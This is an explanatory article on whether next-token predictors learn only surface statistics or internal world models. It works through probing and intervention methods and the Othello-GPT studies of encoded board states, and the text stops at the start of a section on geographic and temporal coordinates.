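# Surface statistics and internal world models in next-token predictors

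## What the dispute is about and how it is tested

A next-token predictor is a model that assigns a probability to each possible next item in a sequence, given the items before it. These items, called tokens, can be words, fragments of words or moves in a game. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, begin as next-token predictors trained on very large collections of text.

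Researchers disagree about what a model learns from next-token prediction. Some hold that it learns surface statistics, meaning patterns in which tokens tend to occur near or after others. A model can use these without working out what the text describes. Others hold that it can also learn a world model, meaning an internal encoding of the state of the thing described, with rules for updating it, which the network uses to predict. The state is whatever determines what can happen next. In a board game, it is the positions of the pieces and whose turn it is. The dispute matters in practice because a model that relies on spurious correlations may fail on inputs unlike its training data, as Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) argue in *Emergent World Representations*, a study of a network trained on lists of Othello moves.

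### Prediction, loss and activations

*Words as Difference Makers* (2026) illustrates next-token prediction with a text ending in "process of knowledge". The model continues it with "acquisition, justification, and understanding", one token at a time, where each word and each comma is a token. At each step the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

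In training, the text itself supplies the right answer. The loss is the penalty for a poor prediction, and it equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, summed over the text:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ is the network's parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. The loss on a token is about 0.11 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. Gradient descent lowers the loss by changing the parameters in small steps. Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss never reaches zero, and a model does best by giving each token the probability it really has in that context. The formula has no term for whether the text is true or for what happens inside the network.

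Most current predictors are transformers, a type of network built from a stack of layers. The network first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer then revises the vectors, partly through a step called attention that lets the vector at one position draw on those at earlier positions. The vector a layer computes for one token is called an activation. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) examined the Llama-2 language models, in which an activation has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on the size of the model. After the last layer, a final step converts the activation into probabilities for the next token. Nobody assigns a meaning to the numbers in an activation in advance, so researchers have to find out whether some of them encode a state.

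### The sceptical claim

The best-known argument for scepticism comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They separate form, the observable side of language such as marks on a page or bytes, from meaning, which they define as a relation between form and something outside language. They write meaning as a set of pairs $(e, i)$, where $e$ is an expression and $i$ is a communicative intent that a speaker can use it to evoke. Understanding means recovering $i$ from $e$. Training text contains expressions but not intents, so they argue that a learner cannot learn meaning from it alone, however much there is.

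Bender and Koller make the point with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands or anything on them, but it is good at statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only need to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. O does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it can only imitate B's replies to similarly worded messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that O must fail here, because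 the task requires mapping words onto real things. They gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models give usable answers to such requests, so that failure is now weak evidence, but the argument from missing information does not depend on it.

The argument is strongest on reference, since an octopus that has only read the word "coconut" cannot pick a coconut out of a row of objects. It does not rule out the octopus working out, from messages alone, that a raft tied up by one rope will drift once somebody cuts the rope. In reply to a related objection, Bender and Koller argue that people keep producing new intents, so a learner without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. But a learner could instead compute, from form, an internal structure that changes as the described situation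 changes. Bender and Koller allow that some abstract structure, such as graphs of which words depend on which, might be learnable from form, but they decline to call it meaning. On that usage, a network could have a world model in the sense defined above and still lack meaning.

Their programming example is easier to test by experiment. They write that a system that has learned the meaning of Java can execute Java code. They argue that a model trained only on the code, without sample inputs and outputs, has no way to learn this. They accept that public code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with outputs, but reply that a developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret those tests.

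Bender and Koller could also cite experiments on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 that fills gaps in a text rather than continuing it as a next-token predictor does. BERT had scored surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Niven and Kao added examples that negated part of the originals, so that particular words no longer indicated the answer. BERT's score then fell to chance, which showed that its earlier high score had come from word cues.

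Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the position its name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They describe a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They also deny that generated text rests on communicative intent, "any model of the world" or a model of the reader's mind. They argue that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that the machine cannot do so. This argument supports the denials about intent and the reader much more than the denial of a world model, which is the one at issue here. The phrase is still used, and researchers still run experiments to challenge the position, as in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026).

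### The rival hypothesis

The opposing view starts from the same training objective. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that a model which predicts tokens well must have understood "the underlying reality" that produced them. What writers describe and think shapes the statistics of their texts. On this view, a model that has to compress those statistics into a limited number of parameters would benefit from representing their causes. Gurnee and Tegmark state the hypothesis more cautiously, saying that in compressing the data, models may learn a compact and coherent model of the process that generated it.

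The argument's weak point is the word "well". It gives a reason to expect a world model where no simpler method predicts as accurately, but does not establish how often that is the case. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) accept that researchers have found traces of states and spatial relations inside language models, but object that the training objective does not force these structures to be causally consistent or to update correctly. They add that many different states can produce the same sentence, so a learner may be unable to recover the state from text alone, even with more data. This difficulty is serious for ordinary prose but small for a complete record of a board game, because the moves determine the position.

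Their experiment is less convincing than their argument. In a game whose rules they wrote in plain language, agents trained on an explicit simulator of the game won about 79% of the time, while language models working from the text won 11%. The agents had both practised the game and had access to its state, so the gap cannot be attributed to a missing world model alone.

### Three senses of "surface statistics"

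Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "world model", which covers claims of very different strength. An invented example helps to separate them. Suppose a collection of short texts describes a lamp. Each text begins with "off", continues with one to five repetitions of "press", then has "now", and ends with the lamp's condition. Every press toggles the lamp, so the text with three presses is "off press press press now on".

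In the narrowest sense, surface statistics are counts of neighbouring words. Language models before neural networks relied on such counts, and Bender and colleagues note that they usually predicted each word from the preceding five or fewer. On the lamp texts, such a model cannot distinguish four presses from five, because the five words before the last are "press press press press now" in both cases, although the lamp is off after four presses and on after five. This makes it easy to test the claim that a network uses only neighbour counts. The claim is false of transformers, which capture much larger windows, as Bender and colleagues acknowledge.

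A broader sense includes co-occurrence over longer stretches of text, meaning which words appear in the same sentence, paragraph or document, in any order. Static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, compress a record of this kind. The claim that a network relies only on such co-occurrence can also be tested. "Ann painted the door red and then blue" and "Ann painted the door blue and then red" contain the same words, so a record that ignores order cannot distinguish them, even though the door ends up a different colour in each. The lamp texts are easier because the number of presses alone determines the last word, so a record of which number goes with which ending gets all five cases right.

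In the broadest sense, surface statistics are any regularities in text. Bender (2024) describes a language model as something that "models the distribution of word forms in text", and taken literally this is true of every next-token predictor. In the lamp texts, an even number of presses goes with "off", and even a network that tracked perfectly whether the lamp was on would be exploiting that regularity. The rules of chess are likewise regularities in lists of chess moves. No behaviour or internal mechanism could therefore count against the claim that a network has learned "only statistics" in this sense.

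The dispute is meaningful only if "surface statistics" refers to counts of neighbouring tokens, or to co-occurrence over longer stretches, used without computing the state. Li and colleagues make the same contrast, using "surface statistics" for a large collection of correlations that involves no causal model of how the sequence came about.

### Why low loss does not decide

Two devices can predict the last word of the lamp texts. One is a table with five entries, which pairs one press with "on", two with "off", three with "on", four with "off" and five with "on". The other is a tracker that stores a single bit, which starts at "off" and flips at every press. Both give the right word a probability of 1 on every text in the collection, so their loss on that word is zero, and further training on the same texts would not favour either.

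A text with six presses distinguishes the tracker from the table. The tracker flips its bit once more and correctly gives "off". The table has no sixth entry, and if it falls back on the nearest one, it gives "on". Low loss therefore shows that a device uses a method that works for the texts it was given, but not which of several such methods it uses.

Trained networks show a related gap. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports on networks that predict random walks on a square grid. Each walk has 20 steps and must finish at a set point. Given the opening moves (left, right, up or down), the network predicts the next one. The walker's position and the current time step together determine the probabilities of all later moves, so they make up the state. The experimenters trained transformers and 60 recurrent networks, an older design that reads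 one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Both designs reached the lowest loss the task allows.

The transformers and recurrent networks differed internally. After the transformers' first attention step, a few numbers describing the walker's position and the time accounted for most of the variation in the activations. In the recurrent networks, the same quantities were present but mixed with other information. In one version of the task, obstacles limit the walker to moving up or down at three separate points. The best prediction of the next step is the same at all three, but the transformers' activations still differed between them.

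Both designs tracked the state, so this is not an example of a network that predicts well without doing so. At equal loss, the networks differed in how they organised the state. The experimenters did not test them on kinds of walks absent from training, which is the test that distinguishes the table from the tracker.

### Probes

Researchers need evidence beyond the loss, and the most common tool for getting it is the probe, a small separate model trained to predict a property from a network's activations. For the lamp, an experimenter would run the network on many texts, save the activation after each press, train the probe to predict whether the lamp is on, and test it on texts left out of its training. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. A nonlinear probe can compute more, which makes it harder to tell whether the network had already computed the property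 or the probe did.

For a property that is a number, such as a latitude, the usual score is R², the share of variance explained:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y$ is the true value, $\hat{y}$ the probe's prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average of the true values. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the average every time. On new data it can fall below 0. For a property that falls into classes, such as on and off, researchers report the share of errors instead.

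A probe's score means little without a control baseline, which is the score the same probe reaches on something that should lack the property. Li and colleagues also ran their probes on an untrained copy of the network with random weights. Even a random network preserves some information about its input that a probe can exploit, so only the improvement over that copy can be attributed to training. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) uses a stricter control for language models, giving the probe static word embeddings instead of activations. Anything the probe can read from these embeddings is available from word associations, without processing the sentence. If the two scores are close, the probe provides no evidence that the network represents more than those associations, but this does not prove that it represents nothing more.

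Even when a probe clearly beats the baselines, two doubts remain. The first is that the probe may have computed the property from simpler features stored in the network. Suppose a network implements the five-entry table with five internal switches, one for each number of presses. A linear probe that gives a weight of 1 to switches one, three and five, and 0 to the others, reports the lamp's condition without error, although the network stores only a count. Gurnee and Tegmark describe the same risk for maps, where a network might record only which country a place is in, and the probe could attach a latitude to each country. They test for this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data.

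The other doubt is whether the model's predictions depend on the information a probe can read. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this doubt about their own probes.

### Interventions

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information it encodes. The experimenter changes an activation while the network is running and checks whether the output changes as expected. Li and colleagues first use a probe to read a state B from the activations. They then alter the activations until the probe reads a slightly different state B′, and let the network finish its computation. If the new predictions fit B′ and no longer fit B, the encoding has a causal effect on the output. In the lamp example, the experimenter would flip the stored condition after the second press and check whether the last word flips too.

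A successful intervention is much stronger evidence than a probe score, because it shows that the network uses what the probe found. It does not show that the network applies a general rule. In the five-switch network, turning off switch two and turning on switch three also changes the answer from "off" to "on", yet the network still cannot answer at six presses. A failure is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues expected a change at a single layer to have little effect, since later layers take in information from earlier positions that the experimenter has not changed, so they repeated the change at every layer from a chosen one upwards.

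### Whole sequences, transfer and mechanisms

Some tests examine only a model's outputs, over more than one step. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes models that predict the next step almost perfectly but fail to encode the street network behind their training routes and produce invalid routes. Testing whole sequences can reveal such failures. One press and three presses both leave the lamp on, so a predictor that tracks the lamp should treat the two histories alike, whatever comes next. If three more presses are added to each, making four and six, the tracker gives "off" both times, but the table has an entry only for four presses. Researchers call a predictor coherent if it treats histories that lead to the same state alike and distinguishes histories that lead to different states. To run the test, they must know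 the true state and its rules, which they do for games and street maps but seldom for ordinary prose. The result also doesn't show where in the network a failure arises.

Tests of transfer train the network a little further on a new task that depends on the same state. Suppose the new question is whether someone in the room can read, and the extra training covers only one and two presses. If the network attaches the new answer to a stored bit, it will also be right at three, four and five presses. If it attaches the answer to a separate switch for each number of presses, it will have learned nothing about the other three. Success suggests that the network already had something reusable, but failure is ambiguous because the network may hold the state even if the brief training did not connect the new task to it.

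The most direct method is to work out which parts of the network compute what, and in which order. In the *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* experiment, the first attention step gives about equal weight to every move so far. Each move contributes a vector, and opposite moves contribute opposite vectors, so the average is the walker's net displacement divided by the number of moves. A second contribution depends only on the position in the sequence and supplies the time. Together these give the state after any walk in the task, and the computation is simple enough to write as a formula.

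The method is laborious, and the grid is a toy example. The same paper notes that larger systems have no such formula for their predictive structure, so researchers would first need a way to break that structure into tractable parts. A trace can also reveal a mechanism between the table and the tracker, such as many partial rules whose contributions add up to the right answer. Even when the mechanism is known, people can disagree about whether to call it a world model.

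## Othello: a board state inside a network trained on lists of moves

Othello is useful for finding out whether a network has a world model, because a short program can compute the correct board position from any list of moves. Experimenters can then compare that position with what they find inside the network. This research began with a network that Li and colleagues trained in 2022, and later groups have re-examined that network or trained close copies of it.

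### The game and the training data

Othello has a board of eight rows, A to H, and eight columns, 1 to 8. The game starts with white discs on D4 and E5 and black discs on D5 and E4. Black moves first. A player places a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of enemy discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The enemy discs in that line then flip to the player's colour. A move that flips nothing is illegal. A player with no legal move misses a turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

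Black can open with C4, D3, E6 or F5. If Black plays D3, the white disc on D4 lies between black discs on D3 and D5, so it turns black. White can then answer with C3, C5 or E3. A player has to know the colours of the discs to find the legal moves, but a list of moves such as "D3, C3" gives only the squares played, without the colour of each disc or which discs have flipped.

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small GPT-type transformer with eight layers and activations of 512 numbers, to predict the next move from such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The tokens were arbitrary labels, so they did not indicate that C4 lies below B4, or even that there was a board.

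The researchers trained one version on a championship dataset of about 140,000 games between human players trying to win, and another on a synthetic dataset of 20 million games made of random legal moves. Random play has no strategy to learn, so the best possible prediction divides all the probability among the legal moves.

On games kept out of training, the most probable next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases for the synthetic version and 5.17% for the championship version, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy with random weights. To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opens with C4, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02% on games outside its training data. This rules out recall of whole move lists but not recall of positions, since different openings can lead to the same position.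 However, a network that recalls by position must already treat different lists as the same board, which Li and colleagues count in favour of their hypothesis.

### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activation at the latest move. Always answering "empty" gets about half the squares wrong. The table gives each kind of probe's lowest error rate across the eight layers.

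| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did poorly, and training the network improved their scores by only a few points. The non-linear probes, which were two-layer networks, did much better. In the seventh layer, their error fell from 26.2% on the untrained network to 1.7% on the one trained on synthetic games. Since the same kind of probe was used on both networks, training must have added a great deal of information about the board.

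The non-linear probe, rather than the network, might still have computed the board, an objection that the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also raises. The comparison with the untrained network weakens this objection but does not rule it out, because a trained network could contain information useful for computing the board that a random one lacks, yet never compute the board itself.

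### Editing the board

Li and colleagues next tested whether the network uses what the probe reads. They gave it a partial game and let it compute as usual up to a chosen layer, with the best results from the fifth. There they took the activation $x$ at the latest move, from which the network will predict the next one, and read the board $B$ with the non-linear probe. They then wrote down a target board $B'$ that differs from $B$ in one square, and adjusted the activation in small steps:

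$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's prediction of the board state, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that prediction is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The update is gradient descent on the 512 numbers in the activation, with the parameters of the network and the probe held fixed. After enough steps, the probe predicts $B'$.

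Because the next layer partly undoes the edit, the experimenters repeated it after every remaining layer, and only then looked at the predicted moves.

The opening described above shows what a successful edit would do. Black has played D3, and White can answer with C3, C5 or E3. Suppose an experimenter flips the encoded disc on D4 from black back to white. On the edited board White can play C5, D2, D6, E3 or F4, but no longer C3. If the edit had no effect, the network would make four errors by predicting C3, which is now illegal, and missing D2, D6 and F4.

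Li and colleagues counted errors in this way over 1,000 test cases. They treated a move as predicted if its probability exceeded $1/2N$, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the edited board. Measured against that board, the predictions averaged 2.23 errors without the edit and 0.22 with it. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the edited board, as in the example, where a black disc on D3 would have flipped D4. The average in these cases fell from 1.76 to 0.18.

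These results are stronger evidence than decoding because the list of moves stays the same while the encoded board changes, and the predictions change to match it. No training game leads to the impossible boards, so the network cannot be retrieving a continuation stored for those positions. Whatever turns the encoded board into moves must also work on combinations of discs that never occur together in play.

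There was still reason for caution, because gradient descent can search a 512-dimensional space for any change that satisfies the probe, and it might find one that works for reasons unrelated to how the network normally encodes discs. Edits using the linear probes gave worse results than no edit at all. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was non-linear "in an essential way".

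### "Mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white"

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that this conclusion depended on how the squares were labelled. The new probes classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Nanda had first described the finding in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a write-up of a personal project.

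The two codes diverge as soon as the turn changes. If Black opens with D3 and White answers with C3, White's move flips D4 back to white, while the disc on D5 stays black throughout.

| Moves so far | Next to move | D5 by colour | D5 by player | D4 by colour | D4 by player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | White | black | yours | black | yours |
| D3, C3 | Black | black | mine | white | yours |

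The disc on D5 stays black, but its label changes from "yours" to "mine" because it is now Black's turn. The disc on D4 flips from black to white and is still labelled "yours", since it belongs to the waiting player both before and after the move.

A little algebra shows why linear probes for colour failed. Let $r$ be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let $t$ be 1 if Black is next to move and −1 if White is. Then the colour is

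$$c = r \cdot t$$

with 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can only compute something of the form $ar + bt + k$. Over the two cases where $r$ and $t$ are equal, this sum averages $k$. Over the two cases where they differ, it also averages $k$. But the disc is black in both of the equal cases and white in both of the unequal ones, so no choice of weights can separate the colours. A non-linear probe can compute the product, and it succeeded.

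With the new labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly on 1,000 held-out games. With black and white labels, linear probes on the same network reached about 75% and non-linear ones 98.7%. Guessing each square's most common state at each stage of the game was right 61.8% of the time. The objection to the non-linear probe was therefore partly correct. The probe did some of the computation itself, but it may have only converted "mine" into "black", without needing to play through the game.

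Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads, the parallel units that carry out a transformer's attention step, that draw only on the current player's moves or only on the opponent's. This fits the code found with the probes. That code suits the task because the rules are the same for both sides, so finding the legal moves requires knowing which discs belong to the player about to move, but not which colour that player has.

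### Steering by adding a vector

A linear probe comes with a direction for each state of each square, meaning a vector $d$ such that activations further along it give that state a higher score. Nanda and colleagues used these directions to edit the board without gradient descent:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", the intervention added that square's "mine" vector to the activation at every layer. To remove a disc, it added the square's "empty" vector. Errors were counted by comparing the $N$ most probable moves with the $N$ legal ones. For flips, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 without an edit to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method.

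This largely answers the worry about the gradient edits. Nanda and colleagues trained the probe only to read the board and did not search for a vector that would change the predicted moves. The direction the probe uses to read a disc also controls what the network predicts from it.

Others have repeated the result. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) re-created the linear probes and reported near-perfect edits. Hazineh and colleagues (2023) found a linear code for the board even in transformers with one layer and one attention head, and the code grew stronger with depth. In the most detailed recent check, *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026), edits left almost no errors even when they changed several squares at once.

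Lee and colleagues also asked whether the code has the structure of a board. Linear probes give 192 separate directions, three for each of 64 squares, and a list of 192 directions does not indicate which squares are neighbours. They trained a probe that must build each direction from a vector for the square and a vector for its state. The score for square $s$ and state $c$ is

$$\ell_{s,c} = \mathbf{r}_s^\top \mathbf{B}\, \mathbf{f}_c$$

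where $\mathbf{r}_s$ stands for the square, $\mathbf{f}_c$ for the state ("mine", "yours" or "empty"), and $\mathbf{B}$ is a matrix that the probe computes from the activation. This probe reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probes.

The square vectors reflect the layout of the board. Lee and colleagues found that about 60% of the vectors most similar to a given square's belonged to squares that touch it. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were. Distance still explained 24% when they replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same positions. That part comes from the statistics of Othello positions, and only the excess reflects what the network learned. They do not claim that the network itself computes with separate vectors for squares and states.

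### How local rules can compute a board

A person can reconstruct an Othello position from a list of moves by playing them in order and flipping discs after each one. Othello-GPT cannot do this because it has only eight layers. The discs a move flips depend on earlier flips, so up to 60 updates have to happen in sequence, and Nanda and colleagues point out that this would take about as many layers as there are moves. The network has to compute the current board from the whole list in a few largely parallel steps.

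Finding the empty squares is easy, because a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when its token occurs in the list. Attention heads in the first layer copy this information from earlier moves to the current one. A linear probe distinguished empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before that step and 98.9% after it.

Which player owns each disc is harder to compute. In 2024, researchers traced individual neurons in Othello-GPT. Each neuron is a unit in the second half of a layer that adds a fixed vector to the activation, in proportion to how active the neuron is. The researchers concluded that the network probably computes ownership with a bag of heuristics, meaning many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board, but they could not rule out that a single compact algorithm runs alongside these rules.

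*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron in the second layer that becomes active if a player has just played A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. The neuron then pushes the encoded states of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". A4 is on the top edge, with B4, C4 and D4 below it in the same column, so the new disc may well have trapped B4 and C4 against a friendly disc on D4. All three discs would then belong to the player who has just moved, which makes them "yours" from the point of view of the player who moves next.

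The guess can be wrong because A4 may have been legal along a row or a diagonal, in which case B4 and C4 may not have flipped. The neuron is active anyway, because its activation does not depend on who owns those squares. A neuron in the previous layer suppresses it when B4 is empty, but no equally simple mechanism accounts for ownership, and in such positions the network takes more layers to reach the correct board state. The rule is also specific to its place on the board, so the same neuron does not handle the same pattern one column to the right.

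Rules like this can still produce a board that a probe can read and an experimenter can edit, because of the way a transformer combines its parts. The activation is a sum of vectors contributed by all earlier neurons and attention heads. If component $i$ contributes $v_i$ with strength $a_i$, a linear probe with weights $w$ computes

$$w \cdot x = \sum_i a_i \,(w \cdot v_i)$$

so the score is a total of votes, one from each component. Suppose that positive numbers favour "yours" for D4. If the rule about A4 contributes 3 and two rules about other lines contribute −1 each, the total is 1 and the probe reads "yours". No single rule has to be right in every position, as long as the total usually is. An experimenter who adds a vector along the "mine" direction casts one more very large vote. Later layers work from the total and have no separate record of who voted for what, so they treat the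 edited disc like any other.

The 2024 researchers also tracked the encoded states across layers. In the first five layers, a square's score for "yours" often rose, fell and rose again before it settled. A procedure that accumulates partial and sometimes conflicting rules would behave like this.

The activation also records which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues read this with a linear probe, which scored up to 97 on a scale where 100 means no missed flips and no false alarms. When they removed the flip signal for one disc, the predictions shifted towards the board on which that disc had not flipped, and average errors relative to that board fell from 1.69 to 0.49. They regard the signal as a hint about the rest of the mechanism, since flips are the difference between one board and the next. Singh and colleagues also mention that Maar found circuits in 2025 that carry changes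 of ownership across moves and do not work by local rules, so the heuristics may be only part of the explanation.

### From the board to legal moves

The network also uses local rules in the second half of the computation, when it derives legal moves from the encoded board. A move on the corner square A1 can be legal in 18 ways, because in each of three directions a run of one to six enemy discs can end in a friendly one. Othello-GPT has neurons that each respond to a small group of these patterns and raise the probability of the matching move, whereas a conventional program would scan outwards from the square until it reached a disc of the player's own colour.

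Singh and colleagues measured how much this account explains. For every neuron they trained a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions such as "Is C4 yours?", to predict how active the neuron would be. Each tree was limited to four questions in a row about the squares, the latest move and the latest flips. In the sixth layer the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When they replaced such neurons throughout whole layers with the outputs of the trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

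They also tested whether the neurons do what their trees describe. For each square, they chose one line pattern that makes a move there legal and turned off the neurons that, according to their trees, respond to it. They then compared positions where this pattern makes the move legal with positions where a different pattern does. Over the 48 squares outside the central block of 16, the probability of the move fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions with the chosen pattern and in 8% of the others. The effect is specific to the chosen pattern, so the trees identify something real. But in about two thirds of the positions with that pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues conclude that there are other mechanisms they have not found. Some of these cases may be due to the trees, which are too shallow to describe a neuron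 that depends on five or more squares at once.

### Other architectures and other rules

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) doubted that probes were the right tool, arguing that a probe can pick up spurious correlations and reveals little about how a network organizes the board as a whole. They trained seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full synthetic dataset, all seven predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time, whether or not they had been pretrained on ordinary text. With less data, pretraining often made the results worse.

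When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates on the same dataset rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Yuan and Søgaard connect this with planning and strategy, but the test only checks whether moves are legal. The higher error rates are puzzling because two steps that each fail less than 0.1% of the time should together fail less than 0.2% of the time.

They compared the models with one another instead of using probes. They took two models' activations for the same partial games and looked for a linear map from one set to the other. The maps fitted closely, with a reported accuracy of up to 99%, and in some cases they did so even when the method had no information about which activations belonged together. They call this considerably stronger evidence than the earlier probes, but that is hard to accept because the activations came from the final layer, just before the output.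 Models that give nearly the same predictions could have similar activations there whether or not they compute a board. The comparison also involves no intervention. Their work does establish that near-perfect legality does not depend on one particular architecture.

*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, also from 2025, uses sparse autoencoders to study the layers of Othello-GPT. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions, chosen from a large set, without labels from the experimenter. With a probe, the experimenter must decide in advance what to look for, and the episode with black and white shows how misleading that choice can be. The study reports features for a disc's colour and for its stability, a concept from Othello strategy meaning whether an opponent can still flip the disc. Strategy doesn't help predict moves in random games, which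 the network was trained on, and corner discs are always stable, so a stability feature might partly reflect location.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) ran a more demanding test by changing the rules. They trained copies of the network on mixtures of ordinary Othello and a variant. They call any internal representation from which the state can be reconstructed a "world model", whether or not the network uses it, but they also tested whether the network used the representations they found. Linear probes recovered the boards of all the games, and adding the probes' vectors to the network's activations changed the predicted moves accordingly.

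One variant of Othello keeps the rules but gives every square a different token. The probe directions for the two games had an average similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. After a single rotation of the whole space in each layer, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled directions given the same treatment. The network had therefore built the same arrangement for both games, although their move lists shared no tokens. This is weaker evidence of a world model than it looks, because the two games have the same statistics apart from the token names, so a record of which tokens tend to occur together could also have a matching structure.

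In another variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. The same list of moves can therefore be legal in both games but lead to different positions, which separates tokens from boards more cleanly. Chawla and colleagues found one shared code for the board, in which the directions for a square differed more between the games if the square's state differed more often. A small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers determines which rules apply. They steered this circuit on lists that fit both games and measured the probability on moves legal in only one of them. Ordinary Othello's share of that probability rose from 48% to 68% when they steered in one direction and fell to 1% when they steered in the other.

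The third variant removes trapped discs from the board. A list longer than about 12 moves that is legal in both games almost always comes from ordinary Othello, so tracking the variant's board would barely help the network predict the next move. On such lists, probes in the fifth layer read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the variant's with about 67%. The network had learned both sets of rules, but it encoded a board well only where that board helped it predict moves in the training games.

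### Late positions and human games

The same dependence on what training rewards may explain why the encoded board is less reliable towards the end of a game. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the encoded board is first correct on all 64 squares with the layer where the predicted moves are first correct. From about move 30 onwards, the moves were increasingly often correct in an earlier layer than the board, and the probes also became less accurate. Most squares are full by then, and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler cues may be enough to predict the moves. The network still used the encoded board, since editing it in positions after move 30 reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several mechanisms run side by side.

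The simpler cues cause errors that the usual error rate misses, because that rate counts only the single most probable move. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that the synthetic version gives to all illegal moves, which would always be zero for a program that applied the rules to the correct board. The sum is low for most of the game but grows as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

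The version trained on human championship games does worse. Its best probes misclassify 9.4% of the squares, and about 5% of its top predictions are illegal. Li and colleagues also measured how much each disc contributes to a predicted move by editing the discs one at a time. In the synthetic version, the discs that mattered were almost always the ones that make the move legal. In the championship version, many other discs also mattered, as one would expect of a network that has learned which moves good players choose.

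The amount of data explains part of the difference, but Yuan and Søgaard's results suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. Without earlier training on text, their GPT-2 made 5.6% illegal predictions after training on the full set of human games. When trained on random games, it still made 10.4% after 2 million games and fell below 0.1% only with the full 20 million. Human games are more repetitive, so a network can predict many legal moves in them by learning what players usually do, without representing the board exactly. This fits a test by Vafa and colleagues, summarised by Cao and colleagues, in which the championship version accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that leads to the same board.

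## Places and dates: coordinates decoded from language models and from word counts

Language models learn from text about the real world, so researchers can check what they find inside a model against an atlas or an encyclopedia. Using a linear probe on the activations of the Llama-2 models, Gurnee and Tegmark recovered the latitude and longitude of places and the dates of people and events with high accuracy. Later work has confirmed the accuracy but questioned what it means, because counts of which words occur together also contain a good deal of geography and history.

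### Six lists of names

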